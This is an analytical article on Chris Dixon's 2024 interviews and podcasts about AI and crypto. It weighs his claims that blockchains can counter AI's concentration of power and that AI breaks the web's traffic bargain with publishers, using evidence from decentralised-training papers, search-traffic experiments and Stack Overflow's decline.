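# Chris Dixon's 2024 interviews and podcasts on AI and crypto

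## Chris Dixon, his book and the 2024 interviews

Chris Dixon is an American technology investor who founded and leads the cryptocurrency funds of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian venture capital firm. On 30 January 2024 Random House published his book *Read Write Own*, which is about blockchains. A blockchain is a shared database and computer that many parties run together, and no single operator can change its rules. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best-known examples, and "crypto" is the common name for the industry around them. Dixon spent the following weeks promoting the book in podcasts, press interviews and talks, and AI came up in most of them. He argued that AI concentrates power and that blockchains can spread it out again. He also argued that AI breaks the unwritten bargain that rewards people for publishing on the web, which he calls the economic covenant. His third claim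 was that AI makes imitation so easy that people will need cryptographic proof of what is real and who is human.

### Career and financial stake

Dixon has two philosophy degrees from Columbia and an MBA from Harvard, and began his career as a software developer, according to his SXSW speaker page, *Chris Dixon*. He then co-founded and led two startups, SiteAdvisor, which McAfee bought in 2006, and Hunch, which eBay bought in 2011. He also invested early in Kickstarter, Pinterest, Stripe and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and sat on Stack Overflow's board. He says he joined a16z in 2013 (some of the firm's pages give 2012), and there he backed the virtual reality company Oculus and the crypto exchange Coinbase. He set up a16z crypto in 2018 with a $350 million fund. When the book came out, he was running four funds totaling more than $7 billion.

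Those funds buy tokens as well as shares in companies. A token is a unit recorded on a blockchain that gives its holder ownership or rights in something. Tokens are central to the better internet that Dixon describes, so he was recommending a kind of asset that his firm holds in large amounts. The firm, a16z, states in the small print beneath Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), *Future of Crypto, Blockchain & Web3 w/ Chris Dixon*, a podcast episode with its two founders, that it acts "in its own financial interest" in its token investments, which may differ from the interest of other holders.

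In *Andreessen Horowitz's crypto boss isn't backing down*, an interview for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) pressed Dixon on token sales. Albergotti said he understood that the first crypto fund had sold tokens on a schedule and returned a lot of money that way. Dixon replied that he was very constrained in what he could say, but that the crypto funds had held 94% of their tokens. When Albergotti observed that the other 6% could be very lucrative, Dixon answered that the funds were long-term investors and had held for several years in all cases.

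Both men may be right. Dixon gave no prices or dates, and a fund that bought 100 tokens at $1 each and later sold six at $20 would have recovered more than it spent while still holding 94% of its tokens. Dixon also said that a16z lobbies in Washington for laws that would lock up insiders' tokens, including those of venture investors, for years.

### Three kinds of network

Dixon starts from the observation that nearly everything people do online runs over a network, and that a network's design determines who gets the money and who makes the rules. Email and the web are what he calls protocol networks, which run on open rules that nobody owns. Anyone can build on them without permission and keep the proceeds.

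Facebook and TikTok are corporate networks, each owned and controlled by one company. The owner can add features quickly and spend heavily on growth. A service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, and this network effect makes it hard for users to leave, so the owner can later change the terms. Dixon measures the result by the take rate, the share of the money passing through a network that its operator keeps. In the book, he says the five largest social networks have combined revenue of about $150 billion a year and take rates at or near 100%, except for YouTube, at 45%. He told Albergotti that a normal business competing on scale and quality takes about 10%.

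Blockchain networks keep their rules and ownership records on a blockchain. Dixon hopes they can match the features and funding of corporate networks without giving any owner the power to rewrite the terms. Advocates use the name Web3 for internet services built this way and partly owned by their users.

He came to this view because of the defeat of RSS, an open format that lets readers subscribe to blogs and that podcasts still use. He told the story at length on The Network State Podcast's *Chris Dixon on Read Write Own* (2024). Around 2007 or 2008, he said, RSS had as many users as Facebook, Twitter and everybody else combined, though he gave no source for the figure. He thinks it then lost because it lacked features and funding. RSS stored no data, so it couldn't even hold a username. People who wanted an identity had to pay about $8 for a domain and set it up themselves, while Twitter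 and Facebook gave them a name with one click.

Dixon used YouTube to illustrate the funding half of his argument. Before 2005, a blogger who wanted to show video had to fiddle with hosting software and pay for expensive bandwidth. YouTube paid those costs and let bloggers embed the videos in their own pages. It also collected the videos on youtube.com, and the audience eventually went there instead. Dixon argued that venture capitalists would not fund this kind of subsidy for an open protocol, because the prize for winning is control of the network effect, and a protocol gives that control away.

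A blockchain is supposed to fix both problems. It can store usernames in a database that no company owns, and the network can reward early users and developers with tokens instead of spending investors' cash as a company would.

Dixon's remedy is harder to accept than his diagnosis. A blockchain was not the only possible way to store the record of who is connected to whom, and Dixon himself recalled that people had proposed a nonprofit modelled on Wikipedia. He told Albergotti that nonprofits cannot raise the billions they need to compete, and that Mozilla and OpenAI both ended up with for-profit businesses. But that is an argument about money, and it leaves his remedy relying mostly on tokens. These must be worth something to early users before the network itself is worth much, which attracts speculators. Dixon knows this, and in the book he separates "the computer", the people who build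 networks, from "the casino", the people who trade and gamble, whose culture he blames for disasters such as the collapse of the exchange FTX.

Dixon explains what he means by ownership with the example of a domain name. He has the address cdixon.org. The domain name system, a sort of directory for the internet, directs that name to the machine where his site is stored, and he controls the entry. If his hosting company raises its prices, he can copy his files to another company and point the name there. His readers can still find him, his email still arrives, and he keeps his place in Google's rankings. Because customers can switch this way, hosting companies have to compete on price and service. Twitter, by contrast, controls what a Twitter name points to, so a writer who leaves loses their followers. Dixon wants social media names, virtual goods and money to work the way domain names do.

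The domain name system is a good illustration of why the power to leave matters, but it dates from the 1980s and works without a blockchain. Dixon's case for the blockchain is that its rules can be fixed permanently. In McKinsey's *Author Talks* he said that a blockchain's code can rule out ever charging participants fees, and he contrasted "can't be evil" with "don't be evil", Google's old motto. In the same interview he discussed NFTs, tokens that each stand for one particular item, such as an artwork or a virtual good. His main example was musicians, who he said can sell NFTs directly to their fans and keep about 97.5% of the money.

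Reviewers disagreed about how well the book makes its case. Fortune (2024) called it the most elegant and sophisticated argument for blockchain to date and praised its account of take rates, but found that it fell short and that its ideas were not new. Molly White, a critic of the industry, found it unconvincing in *Chris Dixon's Read Write Own*, published in Citation Needed. Only two sections near the end of the book cover AI, one on paying creators and one on deepfakes, and they fill about ten of some 230 pages. Dixon connected AI to the rest of his theory in the interviews.

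### The appearances

The main ones in 2024 were these:

- 28 January: The Network State Podcast, with Balaji Srinivasan, a former colleague at a16z. They talked for about 73 minutes, and AI takes up only a handful of passages.
- From 30 January: a limited series about the book on a16z crypto's own podcast. The last episode, a16z crypto's *Money, power, politics, and the internet's next battleground*, has "where AI comes in" among its listed topics.
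- 31 January: the Semafor interview with Albergotti. AI figures in several answers, on concentration, on regulation and on deepfakes.
- 27 February: Turpentine VC's *Andreessen Horowitz GP Chris Dixon on Crypto, AI, and Web3* (2024), recorded for another podcast, Moment of Zen, with Erik Torenberg, Dan Romero and Antonio García Martínez. Two chapters on AI fill about 12 of its 81 minutes.
- 28 February: the Ben and Marc Show, with Horowitz and Andreessen. The relation between AI and cryptocurrencies is one of three subjects in the episode's description. This is the same conversation that closed the a16z crypto series.
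- March: a session at SXSW, which the crypto news outlet The Defiant released as The Defiant's *How Blockchains and Tokens Are Powering the Next Internet Revolution*. The chapter on AI content lasts just under eight minutes.
- 19 March: a public event in San Francisco, Commonwealth Club's *Chris Dixon* (2024), with the CNBC reporter Kate Rooney. AI appears in the announcement only as one of the things blockchains might support.

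Three more conversations about the book are undated on their web pages. Rose's *Chris Dixon, Building The Next Era Of The Internet* spends about six minutes on AI and the protection of creators, and returns to AI at the end. *Empty Rooms*, from Capital Allocators, a programme for professional investors, covers crypto after the fall of FTX, and its description doesn't mention AI. Raju Narisetti's interview for McKinsey covers AI in the most depth. Roughly a third of the text is about AI, mostly how creators will earn a living.

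Only three of these appearances have a full published text. The Semafor and McKinsey interviews are edited for print. The Network State transcript is complete but machine-made, with errors such as "Scare Slayer" for "scarce layer", and it sometimes attributes the second half of a sentence to the wrong speaker. For the rest, the public record consists of show notes, chapter lists and event pages. These show that Dixon discussed AI, and in some cases for how long, but not what he argued.

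Dixon already knew most of the hosts. Horowitz and Andreessen founded a16z, the firm where he works. Srinivasan opened by comparing their ten years of talking about crypto to "raising a child together". Romero founded Farcaster, a blockchain-based social network that a16z had funded. The friendly hosts gave Dixon time to explain the mechanics of RSS and YouTube. Srinivasan did challenge his account of RSS, pointing out that the format suited static posts better than a live social network. Dixon agreed and said that this was why it failed. But in the published texts, the questions an outsider would ask came from Albergotti: who profits from the token sales, why a given idea needs a blockchain, and whether an ordinary cooperative would work instead.

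### From a16z Crypto to a16z Frontier

Albergotti also asked why Dixon was still explaining crypto when so many of his colleagues had moved on to large language models. "I could go do AI," Dixon said. "I just really believe in this."

On 22 October 2026, Dixon announced in *a16z Frontier* (cdixon, 2026), published under his online name, that a16z Crypto would become a16z Frontier. He widened the firm's newest fund from crypto startups to companies building new technologies of any kind, but promised to keep investing in crypto and lobbying for its regulation. His first reason was that blockchains had spread so widely among banks and payment companies that the label "crypto company" no longer meant much, and it made more sense to define a company by what it does. His second was that AI had advanced enough to support entirely new products, including networks in which people and AI agents work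 and trade together.

Blockchains still have a role, mainly in letting machines pay each other and in helping new networks get started. The announcement does not include the January 2024 warning that AI would entrench a few large companies unless blockchains counteracted this.

Grigera Naón (2026), in *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops 'crypto' from name of blockchain fund*, called the name change a reversal. When a16z raised the $2.2 billion fund in May 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune that it was "100% dedicated to investing in crypto entrepreneurs". The rival investors Paradigm and Haun Ventures had already widened their scope. a16z Crypto had in practice done the same, and in June it led a $33 million investment in Ornn, which makes financial products for the AI computing market. Writing for the crypto news site Protos, Tomlin (2026) reviewed the firm's old forecasts in *A16z's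 crypto predictions aged like milk*. In 2022 Dixon announced "the golden era of web3". In 2023 his partner Ali Yahya, who has since said he is leaving the firm, teased "fair weather" investors for abandoning crypto to chase AI. Tomlin also linked to another Protos article, whose headline contrasts a16z's portfolio with Dixon's statement that the firm does not sell its tokens.

The distribution of venture investment offers a simple explanation for the change. *a16z“杀死”Crypto* ("a16z 'kills' crypto"), a 2026 essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), put worldwide venture investment in the first half of 2026 at $510 billion, with most of it in AI and only $10.8 billion in crypto. Following the market does not refute Dixon's theory of networks, and he never promised to stay out of AI. But he had presented his commitment to crypto as a sign of conviction, and the change weakens that sign.

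An essay in Huxiu raises a more serious objection. It argues that blockchains did win wide use, through bitcoin funds and stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. But much of that activity runs on systems that are centralised or admit only approved parties, so the technology succeeded without bringing the user ownership in the web3 story. Farcaster, the network that came closest to testing Dixon's account of RSS, could store usernames and had not run out of money, yet it had only about 250,000 monthly users when its founders returned $180 million and sold the protocol. Dixon could reply that the money was venture capital, which is a different kind of subsidy from paying users in tokens, but he could hardly still claim that open social networks stay small only because nobody will fund them.

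## The claim that AI concentrates power and blockchains can spread it

In January 2024 Dixon feared that AI would finish what Facebook and Twitter had begun. He made the argument in several answers of the Semafor interview, and in order it goes like this:

1. Five companies already control the internet.
2. AI rewards companies that have money, computing power and data, so it will entrench them further.
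3. Regulation may help, but it cannot undo the concentration by itself.
4. Companies change the rules once people depend on them, and nonprofits that need a lot of capital turn into businesses, so neither can make a lasting promise.
5. Blockchains can, because their code fixes the rules.
6. The internet services of the AI era should therefore run on blockchains.

The last step is weak largely because it assumes that the power AI creates is power over networks. A token can record who owns a username, who collects a fee or who may vote on a rule change. But control of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time, depends on chips, capital and skilled people, which a record of ownership does not supply.

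### Whether AI entrenches the same companies

Even hostile reviewers accept Dixon's starting point, that a few companies dominate the internet. Dixon told McKinsey that the five biggest technology companies made up half the market value of the Nasdaq, up from a quarter ten years earlier. In March 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Chris Dixon on Blockchains, AI, and the Future of the Internet*, that fewer than ten services carry 90% of internet traffic. Market value is a rough measure of control, since Apple earns much of its money by selling phones, and Dixon gave no source for the traffic figure. But his argument depends little on the exact number of dominant companies.

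Whether AI will entrench these particular companies is less clear. AI costs enough to favour rich companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of research on the growth of the industry, reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Yet three new companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, started the boom, and the same collection estimates that they used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. AI could well concentrate power in a few companies other than the ones Dixon had in mind.

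In 2025, Dixon told Cowen that he didn't know whether startups or incumbents would capture most of the new market value from AI. He said startups captured something like 90% of the new value the internet created, while incumbents captured about 90% of what smartphones created. He called a repeat of the smartphone pattern the "degenerate outcome" for a venture capitalist, but said it might be really good for society because consumers would get most of the benefit. He also thought the underlying models might become a commodity that many companies know how to make. These last two remarks don't fit easily with the warning he gave a year earlier.

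Dixon's theory of networks makes the claim that AI concentrates power even harder to support. In January 2024 he said on The Network State Podcast that network effects were the strongest force in the history of business. A year later, in *AI, Crypto, and Building the Next Internet with a16z’s Chris Dixon* (George and Dixon, 2025), he told a colleague at a16z that ChatGPT and Claude don't seem to have strong network effects and that their switching costs are relatively low. He didn't expect user data to change this, because he thought most of what any one person does would improve a model very little. He saw a price war as the danger for these companies.

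On that account, an AI lab looks a lot like the hosting companies Dixon holds up as a good example, because its customers can leave. A lab may still grow enormous because so few can afford to build a frontier model, but that advantage comes from scale. Dixon offers blockchains as an answer to lock-in, which makes a social network hard to leave. They do little for someone who can already switch from ChatGPT to Claude in an afternoon.

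Dixon could answer that the model matters less than the channels that carry it to people. He told Cowen that Facebook would push its Llama models "through all their channels" and that Google would do the same, and some of those channels have network effects. This supports the claim for Facebook and Google but not for OpenAI or Anthropic. In his conversation with George, he also wondered whether crypto could supply the network effects that AI products lack. He blames network effects for the state of the internet, so this hope is odd unless users actually end up owning the result.

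### Regulators, nonprofits and promises in code

Dixon told Albergotti that he supports regulatory approaches, but that stopping Adobe from buying the design software company Figma would not decentralise the internet. He said Facebook's purchase of Instagram was the one that mattered. If so, regulators could have made a difference by blocking it. His example shows that they acted too late, but he needs to show that regulation is not enough even when regulators act in time.

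His better argument is that rules can backfire. He told McKinsey that the European privacy law GDPR was a huge benefit to Facebook and Google, which have thousands of people working on compliance, and that requiring certification for frontier AI models would also favour large companies. This is a fair worry about paperwork, but it applies much less to merger control or to a rule requiring only the largest platforms to let users take their contacts elsewhere. His own remedy needs lawmakers too. In *A16z’s Chris Dixon on crypto regulation in the UK*, an interview for the European startup news site Sifted, he told Sraders (2024) that legal grey areas scare good entrepreneurs away from blockchains but don't deter bad ones.

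Dixon argues against nonprofits by citing Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit research lab. Both turned to for-profit business because they lacked capital. He allowed that some large nonprofits have worked. So the two cases show that a nonprofit struggles to pay for something very expensive, but they are weaker evidence of whether it can keep a promise. His remedy faces the same funding problem, because a frontier model is expensive whoever builds it. A blockchain network might raise the money by selling tokens, but the buyers would want a return, just as OpenAI's investors do.

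Linux, which Dixon likes to cite for other purposes, is a counterexample. By his estimate, the free operating system has more than 90% of its market. It has no blockchain, but its licence lets anyone copy the code and continue the project if the people in charge abuse their control, a binding commitment that has lasted for decades. This works for software because copying it is free. A service that has to store everyone's data and pay for servers is harder to copy and run independently, so a blockchain may help there.

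Dixon told McKinsey that a blockchain can make a promise in code "in a way that can never change", which overstates what it adds. Molly White objects in Citation Needed that blockchains' code changes regularly, and that Dixon admits as much when he writes about communities agreeing on updates. Both are partly right. A developer can write a program on a blockchain so that nobody can edit it afterwards, but the blockchain's own software changes whenever enough of the people who run it install a new version. It is more accurate to promise that no single party can change the rules alone. Twitter's users don't have even that protection, so it has some value, but how much depends on who the parties are.

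In many blockchain networks, voting power depends on token holdings, so large holders decide. White doubts that community governance is safe from capture and notes accusations that executives at Helium, an a16z-backed wireless network, hoarded its tokens to enrich themselves. Critics also accuse a16z and other venture firms of using their influence to dump tokens on the market before ordinary investors can sell (Roberts, 2024, *In ‘Read Write Own,’ venture capitalist Chris Dixon makes a serious case*). Roberts does not decide whether the charge is fair.

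Neither reviewer gives figures for who owns how much, and Dixon gave none when he told Albergotti that the value of Bitcoin and Ethereum had gone to their communities. The lock-ups he favours would stop insiders from selling early, but would also leave them with their tokens, and any votes attached, for longer. He said a16z had kept 94% of its tokens, which is evidence of patience but doesn't show that ownership has spread, since those tokens stayed with a16z.

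### Control of the models

Albergotti said that there were big technical hurdles to training and running AI models on a distributed network of computers, and asked whether this was where Dixon could take part in the AI boom. Dixon replied that mobile phones, social networks and cloud computing had reinforced one another fifteen years earlier, and that he expected AI, crypto, virtual reality and self-driving cars to do the same. He then moved on to deepfakes without addressing the hurdles.

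Dixon gave a fuller answer in February 2025, when he told George that the core question was whether a small set of companies or a broad community would control AI. The first thing to ask, he said, was whether the models are open source. Next came open services, and his example was Gensyn, a British company in which a16z had invested. Gensyn is building a market for spare computing power. A startup that needs more computing power submits a job, and the network passes the work to people with idle machines, much as Airbnb fills spare rooms.

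Training a large model this way is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Links in a data centre carry hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few microseconds, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet. Home connections are far slower. In 2025 Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported an expert's view that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible.

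Researchers have since made progress by having the machines communicate less. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest open effort, which coordinated its participants through a blockchain called Bittensor. Each participant trained a separate copy of the model for 30 steps, compared it with the shared version, and sent only the largest changes, compressed more than 146-fold. A validator tested a sample of these updates to see whether they reduced the model's errors, and chose which ones to use. It marked down participants whose updates helped less on their assigned data than on other data, a sign that they may have copied someone else's work. The system rewarded useful contributions, and anyone with the hardware could join.

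The resulting model had 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Meta's model. These results are respectable because Meta trained on nearly twice as much text, but LLaMA-2 came out in 2023.

This is close to what Dixon hoped for and is the best evidence for his view. A blockchain helped strangers with no reason to trust one another train a large model together. But each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which rules out nearly all individuals. Participation fell short at one stage, and the team had to extend the training schedule. The participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the team did the final fine-tuning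 separately.

A run that did rely mostly on consumer hardware was much smaller. *Agora* reports that 330 contributing machines trained Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters, in 40 days. Covenant-72B took about 18 times as much computation, by the common rule of thumb of multiplying a model's parameters by the amount of training text.

Both remain far from the frontier. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest earlier models of this kind, including the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, had used about a thousand times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used roughly eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, which is still between a hundred and a thousand times less than Grok 4, and the big companies have made progress since.

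Training a model on computers hundreds of miles apart also does not necessarily spread control, because one company can own them all. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between volunteers who train a model over the internet and large companies that spread one training run over several data centres, as Google has already done with Gemini. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains why the second approach appeals to companies, which can build smaller sites wherever the electricity grid has spare capacity and run them as one.

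Gensyn's progress is hard to judge. Its *GPT@home* argues that decentralised training is the future, but concedes that only the biggest players can now afford frontier training. None of the large internet-trained models that Epoch AI and Lidin et al. compare came from Gensyn. Whether customers pay to use Gensyn's marketplace is a better test, since a marketplace doesn't need a famous model of its own.

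Helium is a useful precedent because it also paid people in tokens to install equipment. White wrote in Citation Needed that Helium was earning about $1,150 a month in usage fees when its parent company was worth $1.2 billion. By February 2025, Dixon said, people had installed hundreds of thousands of its transmitters, and it was selling phone service for $20 a month, compared with Verizon's $70. Tokens can clearly get people to install hardware, but paying customers took longer to arrive. A market for AI computing would have to win customers from cloud companies with faster connections.

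Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have done more than any of this to spread AI, and they need no blockchain. Dixon more or less agrees. He told Sraders in 2024 that good open models would let a startup compete with Adobe or Google. In 2025 he told Cowen that strong open-source AI was the one issue he would pick to make the future of AI better. He thought people might soon get all their news and political information from an AI, so it mattered that outsiders could inspect it and choose another.

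Cowen asked what this would mean for a country like Peru, which might hand its schools, treasury and defence to foreign AI systems. Dixon replied that Peruvians could adjust an open model such as DeepSeek's for themselves. Cowen pointed out that they would probably still need a foreign firm to help them use it, and Dixon acknowledged that these were hard questions.

Dixon also says open models are vulnerable because they depend on companies willing to keep releasing them. He told George that Meta could change its policy on Llama at any time, and that outsiders can't reproduce such models because the data behind them is often secret. He is right that a company could withhold its next model, but nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a published model is as hard to withdraw as anything on a blockchain.

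### White's and Cowen's objections

White agrees with Dixon that a few companies have too much power over the web, but she complains that his firm helped them get it. Roberts notes that a16z invested early in Facebook and Twitter, and it later helped fund Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. When Sraders asked about this, Dixon said that many of them had not expected the internet to become so consolidated. That may well be true, but it fits poorly with his view that investors were paying for control of a network effect.

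White also doubts that the remedy needs a blockchain. She points out that RSS and the social network Mastodon still work, and in 2024 she found no blockchain project in Dixon's book that had provided a non-speculative service at any scale. Dixon can now point to payments. He told Cowen in 2025 that stablecoins had carried $3.5 trillion of transactions in the previous month, citing a dashboard run by Visa. But he also conceded that some of the wars in social networking might be "fought, and they're over", because an established network can keep its users even against a much better competitor. This is a large concession, because his original examples of harm came mostly from social networks.

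Cowen argued from the user's perspective. He said that YouTube's search and recommendations are excellent and that he is far happier listening to music than he was twenty years ago, and asked why he isn't simply better off. He suggested that a centralised company should also innovate faster, because monopoly profits give it the money and the motive. He also said that anyone is free to start a decentralised rival, but that nobody had urged him to try one in at least five years.

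Dixon accepted that the corporate services won because they were better. He again attributed much of their advantage to subsidies, and said a blockchain program can provide subsidies too, since it can hold money and spend it according to fixed rules. His example for innovation was Linux, which was a mess in the 1990s but overtook its rivals because programmers anywhere could reuse each other's work. He calls this composability and compares its effect to compound interest.

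Linux is a strong answer to the claim that only monopolies innovate, but it answers Cowen's complaint less well because it succeeded mainly inside servers and devices, where engineers choose it and most people never see it. Dixon's case would be stronger if he argued about the future, as he sometimes does. Users may be better off with YouTube today but worse off in ten years if nobody can challenge it. To support that argument, he would need evidence of the products people are missing, which is hard to find.

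### Views on AI risk and policy

Dixon repeatedly called himself pro-AI and spent little time on its dangers. On The Network State Podcast, he gave examples of technologies that can do good or harm, saying that nitrogen makes fertiliser or explosives and that AI can create bioweapons or enable a "new golden age of creativity". He wanted lawmakers to study each technology, then write policy that maximises the good and minimises the bad, instead of picking sides or waiting for the courts. He said much the same to Albergotti, and in 2025 he told Cowen that Congress would have to settle questions of AI safety.

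This principle is reasonable, but it is difficult to apply when the same feature of a technology produces both good and bad, as with open models. Dixon told Sraders that governments should regulate AI at the application layer, not the infrastructure. That would mean rules for a medical chatbot, for example, but not for the model it runs on. If someone downloads a model to help make a bioweapon, there is no application provider to regulate, and the only company a regulator could reach is the one that released the model.

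Spreading out the training raises the same problem. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* observes that large data centres give governments an attractive way to regulate AI because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Epoch AI adds that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind training in data centres. If Dixon's programme succeeded, it would weaken these controls as well as the companies. That trade-off may be worth making, but he never discussed it.

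Dixon was suspicious of AI companies' claim that they kept their research secret for safety. He told George that AI researchers had published everything ten years earlier, and then the field closed. He thought this was "also very good for their defensibility", meaning that it protected the companies from competitors. He is probably right, but that doesn't make the safety reason false. His own side has interests too. His firm, a16z, had invested in Mistral, a French maker of open models, and he told Sraders that venture capital is not a good business without a level playing field.

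In his 2024 interviews with Semafor, McKinsey, Sifted and Network State, and his 2025 conversations with George and Cowen, Dixon did not discuss the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. He came closest when Cowen suggested that AIs might create their own currency. Dixon thought this quite possible, and said it would depend on what people allow AIs to do and which systems they connect them to. His firm, a16z, took up the wider question without him in April 2026 in *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), where his partner Eddy Lazzarin, Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI's progress. When Dixon announced the renamed fund that October, posting as cdixon, he described AI agents that increasingly act on their own as an opportunity for founders.

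## The claim that AI breaks the bargain between websites and search engines

Billions of people chose to put recipes, travel guides and programming advice online. Dixon thinks many did so because search engines and social networks sent them visitors, who were worth money. He calls this exchange an economic covenant. His account of how AI damages it has held up well and doesn't depend on blockchains, but his proposals for repairing it have much less support.

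### How the bargain worked

A recipe site, for example, lets Google copy its pages into an index and show a snippet of a line or two in the search results. Google puts a link next to the snippet, and the site earns money from people who click it, through ads or subscriptions.

Dixon told McKinsey that Google at first relied on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission, arguing that it took only a snippet. Some publishers protested, but they could opt out. Once Google dominated search, a publisher that opted out would lose most of its business, so Google could set the terms alone. Even so, Dixon told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that the arrangement had "worked reasonably well".

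Google had already weakened the bargain before chatbots arrived. In a practice called one-boxing, it shows a site's answer in a box on its own page, so users don't need to visit the site. Dixon saw this happen while he was on Stack Overflow's board. He said on The Network State Podcast that it is one of the biggest fears of anyone running a content site, because traffic can drop overnight. He told George that Wikipedia, lyrics sites and travel sites went through the same thing, but that the system as a whole still worked.

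A chatbot can replace a visit to almost any page. Someone who asks for ten restaurants in New York gets the list in the reply, and Dixon asked why anyone would click on links even if the chatbot added them. He also thinks there is something unfair about the training, because people published their pages expecting visitors and AI companies used those pages to build products that make the visits unnecessary.

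In January 2024 Dixon predicted that site owners would respond by restricting access to their content, including with more paywalls. Reddit and Twitter had already restricted their programming interfaces, which let outside software read their data, because they felt that AI companies had taken their content. He told McKinsey that sites would block their content from search and artists would take down their work, while AI companies would pay people in offshore offices to make replacement pictures. By 2025 he was comparing the web's future to American television in the 1970s, which had four channels.

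Dixon himself gives a cause besides AI. He complained on the same podcast that social networks, one of the two parties he says owe websites traffic, now try to keep people inside their apps by demoting posts that contain links.

### What AI answers do to visits and income

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google has placed on many results pages since 2024. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had about 1,000 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For some, the extension removed the summaries and moved the ordinary results up. Over 95% of users noticed no change or weren't sure. On searches where Google would normally show a summary, people clicked through to outside websites 0.61 times per search without it and 0.38 times with it.

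Suppose people make a million searches of this kind about cooking, and a recipe site gets a tenth of the clicks to outside sites and earns two cents per visit. Without summaries, the searches produce 610,000 of these clicks, so the site gets 61,000 visits and earns $1,220. With summaries, it gets 38,000 visits and earns $760, or 38% less.

Google showed summaries on only about 42% of the searches in the experiment. On the others, people using the ordinary version of Google made 0.63 clicks per search. With that mix, the site's income from a million searches falls from about $1,243 to $1,050, a loss of 16%. Many sites can survive that, but the share of searches with summaries can grow. Sites that rank first also lose more than average. When the summary is at the top of the page, clicks on the first ordinary result fall from 0.23 per search to 0.12.

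Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found a larger gap in the browsing records of 900 US adults. These adults clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, against 15% without one, and clicked a link inside the summary on 1%. But Pew was comparing different searches, since Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, and people may click less on those anyway. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem through random assignment, though they only studied people using Chrome on a desktop computer.

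Dixon concedes that getting the answer directly is probably better for users. But people in the experiment who didn't see the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches, so there is little support even for this. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks at 39.8% and reported that visitors who clicked through stayed no longer when a summary was present, although Google had claimed that these visits were of higher quality. Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks were "relatively stable". More searching could in principle make up for fewer clicks per search, but searching did not increase in the experiment.

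Chatbots themselves have a slower effect. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Padilla, Lam and colleagues of 2,041 people who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. For about five months they searched as much as before, and then their searches fell by 21.7%. Their traffic to the 500 biggest websites held steady, but traffic to about 4.5 million of the smallest fell by 41.8%. These were early adopters, who may differ from everyone else, but the results closely match Dixon's fear that the big services will survive while the rest of the web withers.

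Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that news sites are making up for part of their lost search traffic with readers who come directly or through email and apps. By contrast, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue.

### Stack Overflow

Dixon's favourite example is Stack Overflow, which he called "the canary in the coal mine". In January 2024 he said its traffic had fallen sharply because of Copilot, an AI coding assistant trained partly on Stack Overflow's answers. In March 2025 he gave Cowen a rough guess that traffic was down 80%.

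He was right about the direction, but there is better evidence that ChatGPT was the cause than that Copilot was. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where ChatGPT is officially unavailable, and two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free ChatGPT was then poor at advanced maths. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the other sites. Experts cut back about as much as beginners, and posts got similar votes to before, so the site was losing good posts as well as bad ones.

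The decline since then has been far steeper. PPC Land (2026) counted 1,442 new questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. AI did not start the decline, as the annual total had already dropped from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and newcomers had long found the moderators hostile. By 2025 the annual total was down to about 109,000.

These figures are for new questions, whereas Dixon was talking about traffic. By December 2024, new questions were 84% below their 2022 average, so his figure of 80% is about right if he meant activity on the site. Visits may have fallen less, because people can keep reading old answers.

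Stack Overflow is also an odd example of creators losing their income, because volunteers wrote the answers for free. The company sells a version to businesses, and according to Techzine, the site's owners have reported revenue growth despite the fall in questions. The loss to the public is clearer, because when a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, nobody else can find the answer later, and only the chatbot's owner can learn from the exchange.

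### Dixon's remedies

Dixon wants new sources of income for creators partly because the big platforms share so little of theirs. He said on The Network State Podcast that his creator friends end up selling things like body lotion. YouTube shares more, which he attributes to early competition from video sites that also shared revenue. He told McKinsey that only 14,000 of Spotify's eight million musicians make at least $50,000 a year. Many of the eight million must be hobbyists, so the figure is less damning than it sounds.

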